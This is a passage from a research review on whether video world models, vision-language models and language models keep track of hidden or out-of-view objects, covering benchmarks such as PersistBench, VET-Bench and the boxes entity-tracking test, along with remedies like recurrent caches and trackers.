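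The tuned model ranked first among the four continuation models and third overall. Its rating implies that raters would prefer its video to one from Grok Imagine, the next-best continuation model, about 78% of the time, and to one from either of the two models ranked above it about 44% of the time. Its videos were only 320 by 192 pixels, which may have lost it some votes.

It also had a large advantage, because its training clips came from an earlier rendering of the same 150 generators that produced the test. It had trained on 10,000 versions of each event in the test, while none of the other 13 models had trained on WROP. Zhang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how much those versions differ. In one place they write that the number of objects, their paths and the kind of cover vary within a generator. Elsewhere they write that the random seed changes colours, materials and lighting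 while the geometry and mechanism stay the same. If the second description is accurate, the model could do well by learning how each of the 150 events ends.

The result would have been much more informative if Zhang and colleagues had kept some generators out of training and tested the model on those, and if they had included the original Cosmos3-Nano in the ranking. They did test a related model, Cosmos3 Super, but as an editing model, so it is a poor substitute. The gap of more than 220 points between PWM-WROP and Grok Imagine could therefore come from the training, from familiarity with the scenes or from differences between the underlying models. Zhang and colleagues caution that they cannot attribute the gap to training alone.

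The exam therefore shows that a generator can learn to bring objects back in scenes like those it trained on, but it provides no evidence that this ability transfers to new kinds of hiding. Similar training taught V-JEPA 2 to keep a ball in a drawn box without improving its score on IntPhys 2, which is a reason to doubt that such transfer happens automatically.

### Covered objects and objects outside the frame

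In most WROP scenes, something covers the object while the camera keeps facing it. An object can also go out of sight because the camera turns away, which happens constantly in generated worlds that a user can explore. A model should expect the object to persist in both cases, but it can handle one without the other.

If a model restores a room correctly after the camera turns away and back, that is weak evidence that it can track objects hidden by cups or boxes. The model can restore a stationary chair by reusing an earlier picture of the room, without representing the chair as a separate object. When a cup covers a ball, the latest picture of that place shows only the cup, so reusing it will not bring back the ball. If the cup then moves, the model also has to move the ball with it, although no picture ever showed the ball in its new place.

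### How generated worlds store what is out of view

An interactive world model generates video continuously while a user steers the camera or gives instructions. The simplest designs generate each frame from a window of recent frames and keep no other record. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, described an early example called Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft that generated each frame from the previous one. If the player looked straight up at the sky, the next frames showed none of the surroundings, so the model generated a new world when the player looked down again.

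A longer window helps but requires more computation for each new frame. Some models instead store descriptions of earlier views and retrieve the ones relevant to the current frame. HyDRA, which has this kind of memory, was trained on synthetic clips in which objects leave the picture and return.

Other models build an explicit 3D map. GEN3C, for example, maps the surfaces visible in a source video. For a new camera position, it projects the map into the new view and generates whatever is missing. This works well for walls and furniture, but the map shows a moving object where it was last in view. LiveWorld addresses this by generating what objects do while they are out of view, although it sometimes shows two copies of a returning object.

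A system can also keep the state of the world outside the video generator. *WorldRuler* (2026) describes several systems in which a program stores each object's condition and applies rules to change it, while the generator only draws the result. WorldRuler itself links each object in its rules to a particular object in the 3D scene, so that the stored state affects the right part of the picture. Similarly, in a conventional video game, a door that the player locked stays locked because the program has a record of it. In these designs, as in ADEPT, programmers supply the assumption that objects persist.

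Some forgetting may come from the software that runs a model. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, points out that this software usually discards a model's internal state after each request. This is harmless for a language model, which can recompute its state from the text. But Lin argues that some world models cannot recompute their state, so they lose their record of the world between requests even if the network could have preserved it.

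### Checking the missing view with 360-degree video

An ordinary video doesn't record what an object does after it leaves the frame. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) solved this problem with 360-degree video, which records every direction at once. Its benchmark, PersistBench, contains 2,000 pairs of ordinary videos cut from such recordings, half with stationary objects and half with moving ones.

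In the input video, a virtual camera turns so that the object comes into view and then leaves it. In the reference video, a second virtual camera follows the object throughout. A model receives the input video and the second camera's path, and must generate what that camera would see. The object is typically in view for 2.6 seconds and out of view for about as long.

The permanence score is the share of frames in which a tracking program can follow the object and a vision-language model recognises it. A separate score measures position:

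position score = average of exp(−distance / √area)

Distance is how far the generated object is from its true position in the image, and area is the object's average size. A frame scores 0.61 if a square object is off by half its width and 0.37 if it is off by its full width.

He and colleagues tested 12 models. The table gives the permanence scores of six of them, in percent. "In view" means that the object was visible to the input camera at that moment. The second column shows whether the model uses an explicit 3D record.

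| Model | 3D record | Stationary, in view | Stationary, out of view | Moving, in view | Moving, out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4DGT | yes | 97.0 | 16.0 | 96.2 | 3.9 |
| CogNVS | yes | 99.3 | 42.0 | 99.8 | 62.0 |
| TrajectoryCrafter | yes | 99.6 | 81.6 | 99.7 | 77.8 |
| GEN3C | yes | 96.0 | 84.0 | 96.1 | 87.1 |
| Imagine360 | no | 98.2 | 34.2 | 98.1 | 25.8 |
| Argus | no | 99.3 | 84.1 | 99.0 | 62.4 |

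All six models almost always show an object that the input camera can see, and all do worse once it leaves the camera's view, though by very different amounts. GEN3C still shows a moving object in 87% of frames, while 4DGT shows it in 4%.

GEN3C usually preserves the moving object but often puts it in the wrong place. Its position score falls from 89% in view to 65% out of view, even though the score counts only frames in which the tracker found the object.

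He and colleagues conclude that explicit records help, citing GEN3C, TrajectoryCrafter and NeoVerse. The table supports this only in part, since 4DGT also has an explicit record but has the lowest scores. Argus has no such record but scores highest on stationary objects out of view. It trained on 360-degree video, which shows what an ordinary camera would miss. That resembles giving a tracker the true positions of hidden objects, so Argus's success is not evidence that permanence arises from general training.

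The researchers suspect that most of the models do badly because the important objects in their training videos nearly always stayed in view. This is plausible, but the researchers compared already trained models that differ in many ways. Testing the explanation would require training the same model with and without videos in which objects leave view and return.

### Events that should continue while the camera is away

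Suppose a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away. When the camera turns back, the cat should be on the bed. A model that shows the cat still on the floor has preserved the cat but has not updated its state.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested this with the WRBench benchmark. They generated 9,600 videos with 23 models, using 25 kinds of scene. Only 2,073 videos (22%) showed an object leaving view and returning clearly enough to judge. In many of the others, the camera barely moved, the object stayed in view or it never came back. A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about the object's position and state in the 2,073 videos. The scores below are the average probability it gave to the correct answers about the event.

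| Model | What it has to work from | Videos with a return clear enough to judge | Event correct in view | Event correct after return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN3C | 3D map from a source video | 73.0% | 0.558 | 0.640 |
| InSpatio World | source video | 62.3% | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| LiveWorld | simulation of objects out of view | 39.6% | 0.541 | 0.600 |
| HyDRA | source video and retrieved views | 33.2% | 0.500 | 0.445 |
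| Wan-Fun 2.2 A14B | camera controls | 17.6% | 0.625 | 0.649 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | text prompt | 6.3% | 0.759 | 0.642 |

Storing more of the scene makes an object much more likely to return, but hardly affects whether it returns in the right state, because a record of where things were doesn't include changes that happened off camera. Lu and colleagues conclude that current models tend to bring an object back in the state it was in when it left the view. The problem was worst when the object changed in place, such as by being folded or tipped over. GEN3C scored 0.559 after such changes, compared with 0.711 when the object had moved somewhere else.

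The scores do not isolate memory well enough to support this conclusion. In 14 of the 23 models, including GEN3C, the score for the event was higher after the object returned than while it was in view. This suggests that many models had trouble depicting the event at all, so a low score after the object returned could reflect that difficulty instead of a failure to update the object while it was hidden. It doesn't show that hiding the object helped, because the two scores come from different sets of videos.

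Larger models were not consistently better at object permanence. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan-Fun 2.1 had a higher rate of clear returns than the 1.3-billion-parameter version (18.2% against 13.8%), but a lower score for the returned object's state (0.621 against 0.657). A second pair of models showed the same pattern, though two pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

HyDRA is the most relevant model for the question of transfer because its training clips were built around objects that leave and return. It followed the requested camera path more precisely than any other model, yet it had the lowest score for the state of returned objects. Lu and colleagues report that when HyDRA had to show what had happened out of view, its output reverted to the style of its synthetic training clips. The comparison does not show what HyDRA would have scored without this training, but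 the training was not enough to make it reliable in new scenes.

### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Genie 3 is an interactive world model from Google DeepMind. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute. In their example, the trees beside a building look the same after going out of view and coming back. They call this consistency "an emergent capability" and contrast Genie 3, which generates each frame based on earlier ones, with methods that require an explicit 3D representation.

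If that description is right, a generator can preserve a stationary scene for up to a minute without a built-in map. The announcement is weaker evidence about general training, because it does not describe the training data or the objective. The example with the trees tests only whether the model can restore a view after the camera has turned away, and the announcement includes no test with a covered object.

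Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the successor in *Genie 4* on October 27, 2026. Genie 4's consistency no longer depends on the video generator alone. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, Gemini models supply reasoning that helps keep the simulation coherent. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one of these models monitors the frames, plans steps and checks whether they have happened. A good result from Genie 4 would therefore not show what its video generator had learned by itself.

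Google DeepMind lists object permanence among Genie 4's limitations, warning that permanence and visual details "can shift or drift over time", especially in longer simulations, after several complex edits or when the user moves around the scene. Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3, so users have less time to leave a place and come back.

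Popular AI also collected viewers' reports of apparent errors in the demonstration videos: a second castle appearing as the camera moved, a square tower becoming round, and a motorcyclist gaining a helmet although the prompt specified that he had none. These reports are consistent with Google DeepMind's warning, but they come from a few edited clips and do not show how often such errors occur. Some of the changes may have happened in plain view, which would make them failures of consistency but not of object permanence.

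Popular AI proposes a better test, which is to repeatedly put an object behind a wall, move away, come back and check the object's position and identity. Of the two large benchmarks, WRBench does not include a Genie model, and He and colleagues left Genie 3 out of PersistBench because the model does not accept video as input.

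## Video questions and the shell game

A vision-language model takes pictures or video and text as input and produces text, so researchers can ask it where a hidden object is. Their usual test is the shell game. A ball goes under one of several identical cups, someone swaps the cups in pairs, and the model has to identify the cup the ball ends up under.

The answer is either right or wrong, so the test needs neither a probe nor human raters. But a wrong answer can have several causes. The model may have failed to detect where the ball went, misidentified a swap, or detected every swap but combined them incorrectly. It may also have failed to represent the hidden ball as still being there, and only this failure concerns object permanence.

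### An audit of real cup games

The Perception Test, a benchmark of real recordings, has 189 cup games among the 3,525 videos in its test set. Liu and Lee found that many of them required no tracking. In some, the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a single frame was enough to find the right one. In others, the recording continued until the person lifted the cups. Removing these clips left 107, of which 65 had exactly three cups and at least one swap.

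Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% on the 107 clips and 31% on the 65, where guessing gives 33%. Liu and Lee contrast this with its score of 80% on what they call the full dataset. If each of the 189 cup games has one question, 80% can't be its score on those games, because Gemini got only 39 of the 107 right and would have reached only 64% even with a perfect record on the other 82. The 80% is probably its score on the whole benchmark, which tests many other skills. The fall from 80% to 31% therefore overstates how much the transparent and distinctive cups helped, though 31% is still no better than guessing.

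### VET-Bench

Liu and Lee rendered their own videos to avoid such cues. Their benchmark, VET-Bench, has 50 cup games and 50 card games. In the card games, the model has to follow the queen of hearts after it turns face down. Each video shows three identical objects and five swaps, each lasting two seconds. After the opening, no single frame shows where the target is or which two objects are changing places.

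Every model tested in March 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5, scored close to 33%. Some gave only an answer, and others described the shuffle too vaguely to follow it. Kimi K2.5, for example, wrote that the cups had returned to their original positions. Gemini 3 Pro listed the swaps one by one and updated the ball's position correctly after each, but some of the swaps it listed had not happened.

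Using two cups instead of three did not help, as accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance for two cups.

The number of swaps mattered much more. With no swaps, most models were almost always right, but their accuracy dropped sharply with one swap and reached chance with a few more. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash often failed even without swaps because they described a long shuffle that never took place. Both models were nearly always right when Liu and Lee asked them where the ball was at the start of the video.

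### What the game tests with and without swaps

The shell game comes closest to testing object permanence when no cups are swapped. Adding swaps turns it into a test of state tracking, which means updating a record of where things are after each change. Chance scores after five swaps are not evidence that a model lacks object permanence, because it may only have lost track of the cup.

When the cups aren't swapped, correct answers are only weak evidence that a model has object permanence. The opening frames show which cup covers the ball, and they stay in the model's context, so the model can answer from them alone. The question "Which cup contains the ball at the end of the video?" also implies that one of them does, and the only options are left, middle and right. A model without object permanence would still have to name a cup, and the one that covered the ball is the obvious choice.

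A better test of permanence would include games in which someone removes the ball before the shuffle and let the model answer that no cup has it. VET-Bench has no such games, but Xie and Alanwar included a control of this kind in their test with coins and hands.

### Seeing the swaps and combining them

*MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) separates perceiving swaps from reasoning about them. In its shell game, the model reads where the ball starts, then sees ten still pictures, each showing one swap. A parallel version describes the swaps in text. The model never sees the ball, so the game tests only state tracking.

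GPT-4o identified the swap in a single picture every time, but it found the ball in only 37% of games when it reasoned step by step through ten pictures. Its accuracy rose to 98% when Cohen and Mooney had it first translate each picture into text and then track the ball from that text. The model could therefore identify the swaps and combine them, but it usually failed when it had to do both together.

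Results varied widely among models trained to reason at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved every picture game they were given, while o3 solved 63% and o4-mini 33%. Without written reasoning, all the models performed near chance, even when the swaps were given as text.

Cohen and Mooney also trained a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, by rewarding it for correct answers. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

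| Training | Swaps in text | Swaps in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| Text games | 92.2 | 27.4 |
| Picture games | 39.4 | 90.4 |

Each kind of training taught the model to play one version of the game but did not improve its play on the other, although the ball follows the same rule in both. Good scores after training on a shell game are therefore weak evidence that a model can keep track of hidden objects in general.

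### Scores in late 2026

By November 2026, the best models no longer scored at chance on VET-Bench when they could reason before answering. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on both benchmarks and on longer games made in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Cup videos, 5 swaps | Card videos, 5 swaps | Pictures, 10 swaps | Cup videos, 16 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
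|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32 | 38 | 36 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96 | 100 | 98 | 34 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84 | 92 | 99 | 78 | 97 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did better than GPT-6 Sol on games with five swaps but fell to about chance on longer ones. GPT-6 Sol got 97% of the games with 50 pictures right, but only 78% of those with 16 swaps on video. Since a picture shows its swap directly and a video shows it only through motion, GPT-6 Sol's remaining errors probably come more from misperceiving the swaps than from combining them incorrectly.

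Other models also improved on real recordings. In *Ask About the Right Moment*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 on the 107 cup games that remained after Liu and Lee's audit. GPT-5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. On VET-Bench, GPT-5.5 scored 94% and 96%, and GPT-6.1 made no mistakes.

These videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so Yang and colleagues checked whether it had memorised the answers. When they flipped the real videos left to right, its accuracy barely changed (91.3%, compared with 92.2% for the originals). It also solved all 56 newly rendered card games. Memorised answers would not produce these results, but training on other shell games might, and anyone can make such training data with the public program that generates VET-Bench. GPT-6.1's success therefore doesn't show whether the ability came from general training.

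GPT-6.1 did much worse on TOC-Bench, a set of questions about objects in real videos, such as whether a mug left the frame or was covered by something, and how often that happened. It scored 52.5%, compared with 30% for guessing. Many of the questions also require counting or timing events, so the low score does not directly measure object permanence. It does show that a model can solve the shell game and still do poorly at reporting when objects in an ordinary video were out of sight.

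### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee's remedy was to have the model write out the target's coordinates before answering. It relied on Molmo2, which could already do this when asked to track an object but guessed when asked where the queen was at the end.

Training only had to connect the two abilities, and it used no video. A program produced 300 text examples, each with a question, an invented path and the answer that followed from the path's last point. The objective scored only the answer, so the model was not penalised for failing to reproduce the invented paths. After three minutes of training on one processor, the model reached 91% on VET-Bench.

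The method depends on the model telling identical objects apart, and most of the remaining errors occurred when the path suddenly jumped from one object to another. Ye and colleagues measured 70% accuracy on 16 swaps, while Yang and colleagues measured 33% on the real cup games, which is no better than chance.

### Handing the cups to a tracker

Yang and colleagues instead let a separate program, the video tracker SAM2.1, follow the cups. Their system, Track, Then Bind, needs no training. For a shell game, it works as follows:

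1. The vision-language model reads the question, lists the objects to follow and draws boxes around them.
2. The tracker follows every cup through the video and gives each one a number.
3. The model watches a clip with the numbers drawn in and answers one question: which cup was the ball under right after it disappeared?
4. A program looks up where that cup ended and writes a sentence saying that the ball is there. The model answers the original question from this text, without seeing the video again.

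With this system, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 28% to 100% on both halves of VET-Bench. When Yang and colleagues changed the question in the third step to ask where the ball was at the end, using the same numbered clip, accuracy fell to 28% on the cups and 36% on the cards. The fourth step also mattered. When the model received the correct sentence together with the video, it answered only 38% of the cup games correctly, because it often relied on its own reading of the shuffle instead of the text.

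On the real cup games, the system raised the same model's score from 34% to 51%. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong cup or losing track of one. A few were unrelated to hidden objects. The questions ask for the ball's position from the player's point of view, and the model sometimes misjudged which way the player was facing. The tracker lowered GPT-6.1's score from 92.5% to 71%.

This design solves the game but doesn't test whether the model expects the ball to persist. The tracker follows only visible cups, and the program includes the rule that a ball moves with its cup, much as ADEPT's physics engine includes the rule that objects persist.

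### Fine-tuning and the cost of each swap

Ye and colleagues wanted a model that could answer without written steps or outside help. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on videos from the VET-Bench generator with up to eight swaps and on picture games with up to 30.

Liu and Lee tried to train a model on final answers alone, without success. Ye and colleagues added labels giving the ball's position after every quarter-second of video or after every picture. With these labels, the model scored 100% on VET-Bench and 92% on ten swaps shown in pictures, but only 37% on 16 swaps in video and 38% on 50 swaps in pictures.

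To find out why, they trained probes to read the ball's position from each layer's output after every swap in a long picture game. Qwen3.5-4B has eight attention layers, separated by groups of Gated DeltaNet layers. After the first swap, the probes could read the position from an early layer. With about every two further swaps, the position first became readable one attention layer deeper, and after about ten swaps no deeper layers were left.

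The proposed explanation is that the network combines each swap with the previous result, which is available only in the layer below, so each new result appears one layer higher. Taken literally, this predicts one layer per swap, but the observed rate is one for every two, so it can't be the whole mechanism. The proof about five or more objects does not apply to three cups, but the fine-tuned network evidently did not learn the counting shortcut.

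### A recurrent cache

RecurrentVLM, the alternative that Ye and colleagues built, changes what each attention layer stores about earlier frames. An attention layer normally computes the keys and values of a token from the layer's input. In RecurrentVLM, it computes them from the layer's output as soon as a group of frames is finished. In simplified notation, with x for the input, z for the output and W for a table of weights,

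ordinary key: kⱼ = Wxⱼ

recurrent key: kⱼ = Wzⱼ

In an ordinary network, only layer 5 and above can use a ball position that layer 4 has worked out. In RecurrentVLM, layer 4 can look up its own result from the previous group of frames, combine it with the current swap and store the new result in the same place. On video, it does this every two frames.

The table compares the remedies, with accuracy in percent. Fine-tuning and RecurrentVLM used the same data and labels.

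| Method | Cup videos, 5 swaps | Pictures, 10 swaps | Cup videos, 16 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written path (Molmo2) | 92 | 34 | 70 | 33 |
| Track, Then Bind | 100 | – | 83 | – |
| Fine-tuning (Qwen3.5-4B) | 100 | 92 | 37 | 38 |
| RecurrentVLM (Qwen3.5-4B) | 100 | 99.6 | 91 | 99 |

RecurrentVLM had trained on at most 30 pictured swaps, yet it got 99% right at 50 and 84% at 100. The ball's position could be read after the fourth attention layer at each of the 100 swaps. Two other changes to the network did not help with long games. One was running the whole model twice, which doubles its depth. The other was a version of Gated DeltaNet whose update can exactly swap two stored items. It scored 99% on ten pictured swaps but 49% on 50.

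The ability appeared suddenly, with accuracy on 50-swap games rising from 35% after 1,000 training steps to 86% after 1,500. Over the same period, the fourth attention layer learned to retrieve the ball's last position and compute the next one from it.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this stored position. Halfway through one game, they replaced the stored keys and values with those from another game. The model's later answers matched the other game in 98% of cases. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone could give.

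RecurrentVLM's success still depended on explicit training. The training videos were all designed around hiding, and their labels gave the hidden ball's position throughout. Without those labels, the model stayed at chance, even with its recurrent cache. The tests also came from the same generators as the training data, so they don't show whether the model could follow cups in a real recording, where the written-path method had failed.

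Recurrence lowered the model's overall score on general video questions. After fine-tuning on the Perception Test's training videos, RecurrentVLM scored 76.7%, compared with 78.5% without recurrence. It was better at questions about the state of things after an action but worse at recalling the order of events, presumably because new results overwrite some detail from earlier frames.

### Question sets modelled on infant development

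In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 vision-language models on 12 abilities that children acquire. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions and arranges the abilities by Piaget's stages. Object permanence belongs to the earliest stage, and using tools and understanding intentions belong to the latest.

The models tended to do worst on the abilities that children acquire first. People scored 88% on permanence, while o1 scored 57%, GPT-4o 53% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%. All three models scored above 95% on tool use. Larger models did better on the abilities that children acquire later, but improved much less, if at all, on most of the early ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack the basic knowledge on which human reasoning rests.

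The permanence questions themselves are a reason to doubt this. In the example Li and colleagues describe, a ball goes under one of several cups, which are then shuffled. A model could fail this question for any of the reasons that models failed VET-Bench, including misreading a swap. The permanence score therefore partly measures state tracking, and it probably makes the models look worse at permanence than they are.

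The scores are also old. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence (2025)* reports an overall CoreCognition score of 84% for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, close to the human average of 87%. That score is an average over 12 abilities and could be high even if one were weak, so it does not show that GPT-5 matched humans on object permanence.

*BabyVision* (2026) tests visual skills that develop early in life, such as telling similar shapes apart and following a line through a tangle. It has no task in which an object goes out of sight over time. The closest task is counting 3D blocks in a picture when some are hidden. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the best model at the benchmark's launch scored 20.5% on this task, and people scored 100%.

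High scores on such questions can also mislead, because a model may be relying on a rule that is usually true. Li and colleagues altered 45 of their questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, applied the same idea to conservation, the understanding that pouring water into a taller glass does not change how much there is. Children acquire this understanding years after object permanence. For each of 192 videos in which a quantity stays the same, the researchers filmed a matching one in which it changes. In one pair, a person spreads out a row of coins in the first video and also adds a coin in the second.

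The 112 models scored between about 20% and 69% overall, compared with 98% for people and 33% for random guessing. Models that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed (r = −0.51), which suggests that many models answered "the same" by default. Almost three quarters of the models got both videos in a pair right less than 10% of the time, below the 11% expected from random guessing.

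In Smith's *Interview with William Yijiang Li* (2026), Li, who worked on both question sets, distinguishes knowing a physical rule from applying it to events in a video. The same distinction applies to object permanence. A language model's training text includes many sentences in which people put things away and find them again, so the model could answer many questions about hidden objects from the rule alone.

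## Hidden objects and secrets in language models

Current language models are good at keeping track of hidden objects in a story. If a story says that a woman put a key in a drawer and then moves on to other things, the model has to use that earlier sentence to say where the key is. Ordinary chat systems built on these models usually fail to remember a secret word that they claim to have picked for a guessing game. The word doesn't appear in the conversation, so the model can keep it only if there is somewhere else to store it. The failure is largely due to the software that runs the model.

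### Objects that a text stops mentioning

Researchers call the first task entity tracking. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used test of it that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. The model reads a list of what seven boxes contain, followed by a series of operations that put objects into boxes, take them out or move them between boxes. It then has to complete a sentence about what one box contains. If no operation affected that box, the model can simply copy the opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024), which used up to 12 operations, therefore separates these trivial cases from the rest.

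The separation matters because an earlier study had read the states of objects from a model's internal activity, and most of its reported accuracy turned out to come from trivial cases. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) describes this history and summarises the first results on the boxes. Models trained on text alone failed, even with 175 billion weights. The first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had been trained heavily on code. Later work found the ability in a model with 13 billion weights after it was trained on an extra 500 billion tokens of code.

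Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that the boxes test is more like running a program than reading. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room. In one, Emma puts a photo in a basket, moves a pen from a box to a drawer, finds a watch there and puts it in the basket. The stories have five levels of difficulty, with up to four objects and four containers. In one version of the test, a model is given two continuations of a story. The character later takes an object from the right container in one and from a wrong container in the other. The model is correct if it assigns the right continuation a higher probability, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

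People who chose between the continuations were right 79% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 89% at the first level to 76% at the fourth, the hardest they attempted. The accuracy of Pythia, a family of open models, rose from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, and matched human accuracy at 410 million. Two models with about 70 billion weights were almost always right at every level. Replacing the objects' names with invented words such as "gallel" changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, so the models did not rely on knowing where people usually keep objects such as keys.

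This is evidence that general training can produce entity tracking, since Pythia was trained only to predict the next token of ordinary documents. Those documents included code, though, and nobody has tested how much the code contributed.

The comparison with people is less informative because people had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while the story stayed in the model's context. Some items may also be too easy. In a published example from the first level, the wrong container never appears in the story, so a model could answer correctly by favoring words that do appear in it.

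### How models work out where things are

A person following the boxes text might update a mental list after each sentence. Tang and colleagues looked for such a list in two language models, CodeLlama-13B and Llama 3.1 70B, by training probes on the models' internal activity at the last word before the answer. One set of probes predicted which box held each object. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12% for guessing. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the final sentence, and these were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

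The model therefore seems to gather the facts about a box when that box is queried, rather than keeping a record of all seven. Tang and colleagues also found no sign that it works through the operations on that box in order from layer to layer. Gathering the facts late need not cause errors, because the whole text is still in the context, but the way the model handles removals does. When a jar is removed from Box 2, the model marks the word "jar" as removed but doesn't tie the mark firmly to Box 2, so "jar" becomes a less likely answer for any box.

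In the original test, no two boxes hold the same kind of object, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where the shortcut should fail. The table shows how often a model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
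| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box and later puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is odd because nobody can remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it. The second is the most relevant to permanence, because a pill in Box 3 should not vanish when someone takes a different pill from Box 0. Erasing the mark from the model's activity restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the mark caused those failures. The larger model made fewer errors, and both models are at least two years old, so current models may do better.

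Models trained specifically on rearrangements learn more systematic methods. For *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the final order of a row of objects after a series of shuffles. Some learned to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, layer by layer, as in Liu and Lee's proof about the shell game. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used pairing to choose among the remaining ones. The researchers found no model that followed the shuffles one at a time.

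Tang and colleagues suggest that their models did not learn this because every operation in the boxes text names the object it affects, so a model can usually find the answer by looking back for the name.

### The A-not-B error in text

Infants who have repeatedly found a toy at place A often reach for A again after watching someone hide it at B. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) adapted this task to text, without a hidden object, in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*. A model reads a series of two-option questions whose correct answer is always A, then gets one whose correct answer is B.

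Llama 3 8B answered 36% of arithmetic questions correctly after 25 ordinary examples, but only 6% after 25 examples whose answer was always A. The accuracy of Llama 3 70B fell only from 28% to 24%, and that of Qwen 1.5 7B rose from 86% to 92%. Accuracy on science questions hardly changed for any of the models. Some of the scores after ordinary examples were below the 50% expected from guessing, so those models had trouble with the questions or the answer format even without the misleading pattern.

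This test fits one explanation of the infants' error, that they struggle to hold back a practised response. It cannot show whether a model has lost track of where something is. Drożdż and Heilbron's stories come closer to testing that. At the second level, the character puts a wallet in a bag and then moves it to a box, and the wrong continuation has her take it from the bag. But the stories do not build up a habit first, so a text version closer to the infants' task would have a character find the wallet in the bag several times before moving it. The scores that Han and colleagues report are for models from early 2024, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

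### The 20 Questions argument

In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chat system asked to think of an object does not choose one. It produces answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and each one narrows the set of objects it could still name. If the guesser gives up, the system names one of the remaining objects.

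They propose a simple check for systems that let a user regenerate the last reply. If the system had an object in mind, it would name the same one every time, but they write that a chat system will sometimes name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. They add that the problem is easy to fix, for instance by having the system record its choice in a monologue hidden from the user.

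### Where a secret could be stored

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) examine whether each part of a chat system that holds information could keep a secret that the model chose during the conversation.

| Place | What it holds | Could it keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the results of training | no, they are fixed and all users share them |
| Transcript | the messages so far | only by showing the secret to the user |
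| Key-value cache | vectors computed from the tokens so far | no, it adds nothing to the tokens |
| Reasoning tokens | text that the model writes before it answers | only if the system keeps them and the secret is in them |
| Stored memory | facts about the user from this and other chats | not as products normally use it, and the user can read it |

Training can store a secret in a language model's weights. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a particular word without stating it, although the word was in neither its prompt nor its training data. However, that model's secret is the same in every conversation.

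The cache is the least obvious case, because a model's internal activity might represent some word while the model writes that it has one in mind. *internal state control is a general property of llms*, a post on LessWrong, reports that 14 open-weight models represent a concept more strongly when told to think about it while writing an unrelated sentence. In that experiment, though, the prompt named the concept. The cache holds only what the program could recompute from the context, so an unwritten word can persist only if the visible text already determines it, as when a model arrives at the same word every time it reads the same opening.

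### The private-state theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the argument into a theorem about systems without private state, meaning information that a system keeps from turn to turn without showing it to the user. Such a system draws its reply yₜ from probabilities that depend only on the public dialogue so far, Hₜ₋₁, and the user's new message, xₜ:

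yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In Hangman, the host picks a word and shows one blank for each letter, and the player guesses letters. Suppose the host shows six blanks, which could stand for "galaxy" or "jungle," and the player guesses A.

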